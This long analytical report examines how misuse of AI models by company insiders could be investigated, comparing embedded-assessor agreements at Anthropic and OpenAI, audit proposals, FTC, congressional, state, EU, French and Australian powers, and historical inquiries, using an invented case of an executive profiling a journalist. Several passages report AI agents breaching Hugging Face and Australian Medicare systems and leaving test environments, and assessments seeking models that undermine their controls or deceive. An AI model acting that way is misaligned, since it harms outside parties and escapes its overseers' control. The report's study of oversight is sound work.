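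Staff conduct was also outside the investigation's scope. According to the report, the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI's security staff began looking into it the next day. OpenAI approved a restart of experiments on 7 July, and the agents set up their main message board the following evening. Investigators examining staff conduct would have asked who approved the restart and what those people knew about the earlier trouble. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but about the agents and the data.

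The Decoder reports that METR estimated a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. METR also thought a narrower inquiry could establish some basic facts more quickly. The six-day inquiry did so, and the investigators found OpenAI's staff forthcoming. But the company had agreed to answer questions about its models, and nobody had asked it to let investigators examine its managers' decisions.

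### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting embedded assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that in the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

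Anthropic announced the result on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined kinds of redaction, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, adds that the company encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

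METR is the only evaluator with access of this kind. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. An outsider who reads that Anthropic has "independent evaluators" should therefore ask which tier they are in.

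In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and report their conclusions. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this was a concern.

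These terms are much stronger than July's, and METR's right to report on "practices" could cover what people at Anthropic do as well as what its models do. METR has also shown that it can publish uncomfortable material. NPR describes an early November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, which led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

Even so, the agreement would leave large gaps in a case like the executive's. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. METR might see that a session had searched the customer database, but it could not read the conversations the model opened, including the journalist's. If the company hired a law firm, the firm's interviews would be privileged, so METR could not read those either. The ban on customer data should stay as the general rule because it protects customers from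 one more set of readers. But an agreement could let assessors read particular conversations that they suspect an employee has already read improperly, if someone independent of the company approves.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors.

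Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them. They will examine OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models, and publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not solely because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

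Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a smaller task: its staff will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refuses, but it cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation behind OpenAI.

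METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.

Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will help to find faults during training. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Whatever its merits as research, an assessment written mainly for the company would be a poor model for an inquiry into that company's staff.

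Many researchers said the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October also saw the terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors had been negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company gets the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

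OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the promise. Transluce, which signed one of the agreements and so has reason to speak well of it, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The redaction terms, though, have improved since August, when OpenAI could remove anything that was not public. Apollo can now also explain publicly how a redaction affects its conclusions.

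The limits on access may matter more than the redactions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Von Arx founded Nightingale, so this warning is not independent of Von Arx's own criticism. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not answer, which should show whether the warning was justified.

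All four agreements concern models and safeguards. thezvi notes that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo may come closest to finding staff misuse, since it will study how models behave when employees use them, but it will be looking for models that secretly disobey. The executive's model did what she asked, so Apollo could read her session and correctly conclude that the model had not disobeyed.

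Slack messages would be more useful in a staff inquiry than in any of these four. The executive's log contains an approval and a list of names, but the executive might have told a colleague in a message what the list was for. Without access to internal messages, an outside team would have to rely on witnesses, whom the company might choose.

### Proposals for broader audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much an audit can establish. At AAL-1 the auditor spends a limited time on a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. In January 2026 they considered this the best that anyone in the AI industry was doing. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a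 near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

The assurance level matters more for clearing people than for catching them. If an auditor at AAL-1 finds the executive's session in the log, and the fingerprints match, the finding is sound even if the auditor saw little else. But if the auditor finds nothing, the leadership may have left the session out. When the leaders are suspects, only an audit close to AAL-4 would justify announcing that no misuse took place.

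Brundage and colleagues come closer to covering staff conduct than the agreements at OpenAI do. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment and records of how the company makes decisions, and to interview staff. Their list of risks includes deliberate misuse of AI systems and theft of models or users' data, which an employee could commit as easily as an outsider. The auditor's main job would still be to check the company's claims and practices against standards. An auditor could find that the approval process for helpful-only models was weak without asking whether a particular executive had abused it.

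They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Several of the authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain from a market in audits, though this does not make the advice wrong.

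Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to get any further information they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. The assessments would run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents, and the assessors would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The assessors would keep editorial control of the reports, and the company could remove only defined kinds of sensitive information.

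These terms are strong in almost every respect, and Anthropic's agreement with METR meets several of them. But Charnock and colleagues want assessors to look first at the monitoring of AI agents, the controls on those agents, and whether models behave as their makers intend. Assessors would check whether employees respond properly when a monitor raises an alarm, not whether employees misuse the systems themselves. Charnock and colleagues do say that assessments should later extend to other areas, including the security of model weights.

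### Audits that companies must have, and one they promised

Illinois has gone further than voluntary agreements. Its law on advanced AI, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with one section of the law. Among other things, that section requires them to publish a framework describing how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

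An audit of compliance with published rules could expose careless staff, for instance if the framework required two approvals for access to model weights and the records showed only one. It would be much less likely to expose the executive, because the auditor need only check what the law requires. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act could also override the Illinois law before that law has produced much evidence.

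The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", while OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Under either description, a company can probably meet the pledge with an assessor that studies only models and safeguards. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI cited the accord and not Altman's stronger promise.

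None of these arrangements is designed to find an employee who misused a model, but assessors who spend months reading internal records could come across one. An agreement should set out in advance what they should do if that happens. At OpenAI, Transluce must first take disagreements about access to its contact at the company, and can later go to executives and then to the board's committee. That order is sensible for a dispute about a missing file, but following it for suspected misuse could warn the suspect. In those cases, assessors should be able to go straight to an independent director, or to a regulator if the directors may be involved.

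Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station permanent inspectors. But bank examiners have a legal right of access that a bank under suspicion cannot withdraw, while METR's access comes from Anthropic. If the six assessors began asking about a senior executive, they would still have only their agreement with the company to rely on.

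## Compelling evidence by subpoena or statutory inquiry

A company cannot cancel a subpoena the way it can end an agreement with an assessor. Regulators, prosecutors, courts and legislatures have compulsory powers, which let them legally demand documents, testimony or entry, with penalties for refusal. In 2026 several of them used these powers on AI companies, mostly because of what AI agents had done. None of the demands made public so far is about an employee who misused a model, but an investigator of staff misuse would use the same powers.

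### How a civil investigative demand works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that it uses before any lawsuit. It can send one to anybody who may hold relevant information, including people it does not suspect. The demand can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath.

Suppose the FTC hears about the executive who had a model compile files on a journalist. The commissioners first pass a resolution authorising the investigation. One of them then signs the demand, which must state the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may violate. The demand might ask for every session in the past three months in which an employee used a model to search customer records, with the approval for each. That would include the executive's session without singling it out, which helps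 protect the engineer who reported her.

The company must now stop any routine deletion of the records. Destroying them to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. Within 14 days its lawyers must meet FTC staff to discuss the scope of the demand, and this is where most of the bargaining happens. The company might object that the sessions contain thousands of innocent customers' conversations, and offer the log entries without the text. FTC staff could reasonably accept if they kept the right to ask for particular conversations later. But if FTC staff agreed to leave senior staff out of the demand, they would probably never find the session.

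If the talks fail, the company can petition the commissioners to limit or quash the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. The FTC publishes these petitions, apart from confidential details, so a company that objects reveals that it is under investigation. The commissioners rule on their own demand and rarely side with the company.

If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to order it to comply. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), judges have asked little more than whether the agency has authority to investigate, whether the demand is specific enough and whether the material is reasonably relevant. The company faces no fine for resisting unless it disobeys the judge's order, in which case the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it until it complies. A company that used every step, including appeals, could probably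 hold out for a year or more.

The company cannot refuse to hand over records because they would incriminate it, since in American law the right against self-incrimination belongs to individuals. The executive could decline to answer questions, but the company would still have to hand over the log of her session. It could withhold its lawyers' privileged notes of their interviews with the engineer.

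### The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026 a senior official confirmed that the FTC was investigating AI laboratories across the industry. The agency planned to demand information and compel executives to testify, according to *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg. The official said that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had been worried about the companies even before the Hugging Face attack.

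The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

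On 26 October, the FTC followed with demands for testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name the companies.

If the companies received the first demands on the day the FTC sent them, the ordinary deadline for a petition was 3 November, though FTC staff can extend it. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported the next day that the agency had taken no formal action against either company and had set no date for the testimony. Outsiders do not know what the companies have handed over and may never know, because the law generally keeps such material confidential unless the FTC uses it in a case.

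The legal basis is the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has used the Act against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure consumers' data.

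The Act can also cover misuse by insiders. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home camera company, settled FTC charges that it had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. The FTC said one employee had viewed thousands of recordings from women's cameras, some of them in bedrooms and bathrooms.

By the same reasoning, the FTC could act because the executive's model opened the journalist's 83 conversations with the chatbot, especially if the company's privacy policy had promised not to use them in this way. But the model found his address, relatives and debts in publicly available information, and took the names of his possible sources from the staff directory. Consumer protection law would probably not cover those parts of the session, although they may have done more harm. If the journalist had never used the chatbot, the FTC might have no case. It also could not use the Act against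 an official who ran the same searches on a government network.

Ferguson has shown some interest in the people behind the incidents. Infobae reports his claim that the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. He has also suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a test that results in a hack. To pursue that, his staff would have to find out who wrote the instructions and who approved them, which is much like investigating an employee.

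The FTC also plans to send a demand to METR. METR is a non-profit, and the FTC generally cannot sue genuine charities under the Act, but it can require them to provide evidence. The FTC could learn a lot quickly by asking for METR's private report on the Hugging Face attack, which includes parts that OpenAI kept out of the published version. But companies might show assessors less in future if they expected the government to collect the assessors' notes.

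### A senator's letter and a committee's subpoena

In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he wanted answers to 16 questions, and a wide range of documents, by 1 October. He complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its own report. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also objected that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed.

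Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report", the same report whose redactions Hawley complained about.

Neither letter was binding. The recipient of a senator's letter can answer only the easy questions, or none. A committee can issue a subpoena, usually after a vote or with the agreement of its senior member from the other party. The subpoena can cover any subject on which Congress might legislate, so a committee could ask about both the executive's list of sources and her search of customer data. Committees also maintain that legal privilege does not bind them, though they often respect it. If a witness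 refuses to comply, the full Senate can vote to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, or to refer the witness for prosecution for contempt, which carries up to a year in prison.

In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website that it suspected of profiting from sex trafficking. The company's chief executive refused to comply. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to enforce the subpoena in court, and a judge ordered him to produce the documents that August. The subcommittee's report of January 2017 used them to show that Backpage had deleted words suggesting child prostitution from advertisements and then published the edited versions. The company had claimed to lead the industry in keeping such advertisements off the internet. A voluntary request would probably not have produced these documents, but even with unanimous Senate support, the process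 took 15 months from subpoena to report.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, asked the government and companies to publish more about incidents, and the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. OpenAI does not seem to have published answers to the 16 questions, and no subpoena from the subcommittee has become public.

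After the midterm elections, the Democrats will control both chambers and their subpoena power from 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what members want to investigate. In November, Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats wrote to 12 technology contractors, including Flock Safety and Clearview AI, about how the Department of Homeland Security uses their products. Ramirez could not compel answers, but she hopes to chair the subcommittee that oversees the department. The House Democrats who asked OpenAI about its three dismissed researchers will also be in the majority from January.

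Congress could therefore investigate misuse by a state body, which the FTC cannot, but it has weak means of enforcing its subpoenas. The statute that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce them generally excludes federal officials acting in their official capacity, and the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute those officials for contempt, answers to the president.

### State attorneys general

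An attorney general, a state's chief law officer, can issue subpoenas during an investigation and then sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information. California sued about six weeks later. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the 80 incidents in the lawsuit Bonta learned about through the subpoena, since OpenAI had already disclosed some.

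Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints share lawyers and contain large identical passages. Each state filed in its own court, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* notes that they also mention cybersecurity incidents. They want civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims.

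Parties to a lawsuit can also compel evidence through discovery. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge settles disputes. In the eight cases against OpenAI, eight judges could order disclosure, but the company can ask them to keep the documents confidential or to delay discovery while it argues for dismissal. The documents must also be relevant to the claims, so a judge would probably refuse a request for senior employees' model sessions in a case about teenagers' safety.

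Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. An overseer backed by such an order would have a much stronger position than OpenAI's embedded assessors, because the company could not simply end the arrangement.

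### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another to more than 30 companies about their training data.

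Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a model's developer to supply documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines. Fines for refusing or giving a misleading answer can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the companies, points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the title of the first requests, "Simple request for information", is therefore a little deceptive.

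If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can demand access to the model through its interface, or access to its source code, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. But neither article lets officials search an office or question an employee under oath. The AI Office could ask how a company controls insiders' access, because signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must protect against insider threats. It would find it harder to ask why a particular executive ran a particular session.

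*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that both companies had answered and that her officials were analysing the replies. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that the office sent them more specific questions on 6 November, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Even a threat of fines cannot extract information that a company does not have, and Virkkunen said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. She also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

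Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The executive's model was also unreleased, but it never left the company's servers, so on the official's reading her session might fall outside the Act. European data-protection law would still protect a journalist in the EU.

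### The French criminal inquiry into X

Criminal investigators usually have the strongest powers, and French prosecutors have used them against a company suspected of manipulating its own system. In January 2025 Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, and a senior public official complained to the Paris prosecutor about X, Elon Musk's social network. They alleged that changes to its recommendation algorithm had distorted which posts French users saw. Deliberately distorting the operation of a data-processing system is an offence in France.

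The prosecutor opened a full police investigation in July 2025. X said it had refused to hand over its algorithm and data on users' posts. It called the case politically motivated and said the experts it believed would examine the code were biased against it. In February 2026 investigators searched X's office in Paris, and the prosecutor summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. By then the inquiry also covered Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced by Grok, the chatbot whose system instructions somebody had changed in 2025.

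Of the inquiries described here, this one comes closest to examining whether a company's leaders misused their own AI system. Police with a valid search order can enter the offices of a company that would refuse to answer a letter. But in this case they could take only what was in Paris or accessible from there, and most of X's engineers work in the United States. French criminal investigations are also secret by law, so the public does not know what the search produced.

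### Australia's parliamentary hearing

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. A parliamentary committee that was already studying AI called the company to a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologised.

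Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts, and that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that his company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

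Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and demand documents, and either House can punish contempt by jailing a person for up to six months or fining a company up to A$25,000. A summons has little force against somebody who stays in California, and the fine is trivial for OpenAI. OpenAI attended mainly to repair its relations with the government. The committee got dates, an explanation and an apology in one day, sooner than any formal demand could have. But to check Orr's answer it would have needed Anthropic's logs and people able to read them.

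The table sets out what each of these bodies can demand and what the public has learned as a result.

| Power | What it can demand | From whom | After a refusal | Public result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | Anyone with relevant information | Court order, then contempt | No documents or testimony |
| Senator's letter | Nothing | Anyone | Nothing | A short statement from OpenAI |
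| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony on anything Congress might legislate about | People and companies in the US, officials with difficulty | Contempt vote, then a court or prosecutor | None known in the OpenAI inquiry |
| State attorney general | Documents and sworn testimony, before or during a lawsuit | The company and witnesses | Court order | Lawsuits, including California's |
| EU Articles 91 and 92 | Information, access to the model and source code | Developers of general-purpose models | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | Replies that the Commission has not published |
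| Australian committee | Documents and testimony | In practice, people and companies in Australia | Contempt | Dates and an apology |
| French criminal inquiry | Search, seizure, questioning | Suspects and witnesses within reach of French police | Police can search without consent | A search of X's Paris office |

### The Church Committee

In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied illegally on Americans at home. A month later the Senate voted 82–4 to create a select committee with subpoena power, chaired by Senator Frank Church, to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee heard about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents, by the Senate's count.

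In 1973, before the Senate's inquiry, the CIA's director ordered staff to report anything the agency had done that might exceed its legal authority. The answers filled almost 700 pages, which officials called the "family jewels" and kept secret. William Colby, who was director by the time of the inquiry, decided to cooperate and let the committee see them.

The committee found that three telegraph companies had secretly given the National Security Agency copies of international telegrams since the 1940s, without warrants. By the early 1970s analysts were reading about 150,000 of these messages a month. The CIA had opened and photographed more than 200,000 letters. The FBI had tried to discredit and break up political groups, and sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to drive him to suicide. The agencies ran these programs largely as their leaders intended,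 so reviewers looking only for rogue employees would have missed most of the misuse.

The committee got much of its evidence by negotiation, backed by its power to issue subpoenas. Agencies often insisted on showing documents on their own premises or with names removed. The White House objected to publication, but Church revealed the telegram programme in a public session, and the committee released its report on plots to kill foreign leaders against President Ford's wishes.

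A parallel inquiry in the House, under Otis Pike, was more confrontational. It moved to hold the Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, in contempt for withholding documents. In January 1976 the House voted to keep Pike's final report secret, and somebody leaked it to the press. Pike had much the same powers as Church, but he lost the support of the House.

Subpoenas could not produce some of the evidence. Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, had ordered staff in 1973 to destroy the files on MKULTRA, a programme that gave people drugs without their knowledge. The committee also could not establish whether presidents had authorised the assassination plots, because officials had spoken in euphemisms so that the president could deny knowing. An investigator would face the same problem if the chief executive had only remarked to the invented executive that it would be nice to know who was talking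 to the press.

The Church Committee published its final report in April 1976. The Senate then created a permanent intelligence committee, and in 1978 Congress passed the law that set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Decades later, that court criticised the FBI's searches for information about Americans.

### The Post Office and remote access

Britain's state-owned Post Office runs most of its branches through sub-postmasters, self-employed managers whom it held responsible for missing money. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system from a company that later became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, Post Office investigators often accused the manager of theft or false accounting. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 people over 16 years, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

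One of the main questions was whether anyone outside a branch could change its accounts. If Fujitsu's staff could alter them remotely, a shortfall did not prove that the manager had taken anything. The Post Office insisted that remote changes were impossible.

In 2012, under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. A former sub-postmaster, Michael Rudkin, told the firm that he had watched a Fujitsu employee change live branch accounts in 2008. In July 2013 Second Sight reported that it had found no system-wide fault so far, but it described two bugs that had affected 76 branches. It then asked for the Post Office's full prosecution files and did not get them. In March 2015 the Post Office gave the accountants notice and closed the working group overseeing their work. Like an embedded assessor at an AI company, Second Sight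 depended on the organisation it was examining for documents, payment and permission to continue its work.

A group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, took the Post Office to court. A former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, testified that he and his colleagues had changed branch data remotely, and the Post Office had to abandon its denial that this was possible. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

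The ruling settled whether remote access existed, but left largely open who had known about it. In 2020 the government appointed a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, to lead an inquiry that could only ask for cooperation. In June 2021 ministers made it statutory, which made it a crime to refuse a formal demand for documents or testimony. The Post Office also agreed to waive legal privilege, so the inquiry could read the advice the Post Office had received from its lawyers.

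The inquiry then published evidence that the sub-postmasters had never been able to see. In a December 2010 email, a Post Office manager wrote that she had just found out that Fujitsu could remotely put an entry into a branch account. Angela van den Bogerd, a senior colleague who was sent the email, spent years defending Horizon. She testified in 2024 that she did not remember the email.

In 2014 the accounting firm Deloitte had also warned the Post Office that Fujitsu staff with the right privileges could change branch data. Paula Vennells, the chief executive, asked her staff about remote access in January 2015, before she gave evidence to parliament. "What is the true answer?" she wrote, adding that she hoped it was impossible. That summer the Post Office was still publicly denying that remote access was possible.

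The lawyers' papers showed that the records had been at risk of being destroyed. In August 2013, after hearing that somebody had told staff to shred the minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults, the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office that this could be a crime.

Even under compulsion, the Post Office was inefficient and not fully open. In July 2023 it disclosed thousands of documents so late that Williams postponed the evidence of an important Fujitsu witness and threatened to use the criminal penalties. The 2010 email became public more than 13 years after it was sent. By then many sub-postmasters had gone to prison or lost their homes, and some had died.

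### Secrecy, expertise and politics

The Post Office inquiry had an advantage because no one could plausibly claim that Horizon was a matter of national security. If an AI model runs on a classified network, the government can refuse to release the logs to an ordinary court or committee, and in the United States it can ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret. A subpoena to the supplier may not help, because the supplier may have no copies of the logs. Investigators would need security clearance, and probably a legal right to obtain the records without the agency's consent.

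A regulator also has to understand the evidence it receives. Anthropic's search covered hundreds of millions of transcripts, and no consumer protection agency has the staff to read a meaningful share of them. The FTC could rely on the company's search tools or analyse the logs with AI models, but the companies under investigation may have built those models. It could hire outside experts, but METR, an obvious candidate, is itself on the FTC's list to receive a demand. The government's testing centre, CAISI, could help, but not in a case that involved the White House.

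Politics can affect which companies an agency pursues. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Ferguson co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and Curi thought the demand for its executives' testimony appeared to confirm this. This evidence is weak, because the FTC says it has sent similar demands to people at companies it has not named.

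A federal judge found stronger signs of political motives in another case. The FTC had sent a civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised X. In August 2025 the judge temporarily blocked the demand as probable retaliation for the group's journalism. A company that receives an abusive demand can therefore sometimes get help from a court. A journalist whose case the FTC chose to ignore would have much less chance, because American courts rarely order an agency to open an investigation. He would have to sue the company himself, which he could do only if he knew the file existed.

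## Establishing who did what

Records from an AI company mostly identify accounts. Attribution means establishing which person was behind an action recorded under an account. In the invented case, the log contains the executive's own account and security key, but she could still say that somebody stole her login, that an AI assistant went further than she had asked, or that an enemy in the company forged the entries. The investigator has to test each of these explanations before blaming her.

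Suppose the company's independent directors have appointed an outside investigator with the right to search every system.

### Preserving and copying the evidence

The investigator starts with a preservation order, a written instruction to stop deleting or changing anything that might be relevant. The most urgent items are those that disappear automatically. Office cameras often record over old footage within weeks, and staff can set messaging apps to delete conversations after a day. The company must also keep the exact model build the executive used, because developers replace unreleased models quickly and nobody could otherwise repeat her session to check whether the model produces such a file.

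The order should go directly to the people who run each system, not through the head of security, who approved the session. The company's cloud supplier and its landlord should get orders too, because they hold records that nobody at the company can easily alter. The order for the session log should cover several months, to protect the engineer.

The investigator's own technicians should then copy each log and disk exactly, within hours and before anyone interviews the executive. They calculate each copy's hash on the spot and leave a sealed duplicate with someone outside the company. They analyse a working copy and list everyone who has handled it. If the executive's lawyers later claim that the investigator changed a file, anyone can compare the file with the sealed duplicate.

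This doesn't prove that the log was accurate when the technicians copied it. Even if the company stores a fingerprint of the log outside the company every midnight, someone could have altered the entries earlier that evening, so the investigator still needs records from other systems.

### A timeline of the evening

The investigator then puts the events in order, noting who kept each record. AI models can do much of the sorting, as they did for METR's team at OpenAI, but a person should read every entry the finding depends on.

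| Time | Event | Who kept the record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 16:20 | The journalist emails the press office for comment | The company and the journalist |
| Tuesday, 17:45 | The head of security signs approval no. 212 | The company |
| Tuesday, 20:52 | The executive's badge opens the door to her floor | The landlord |
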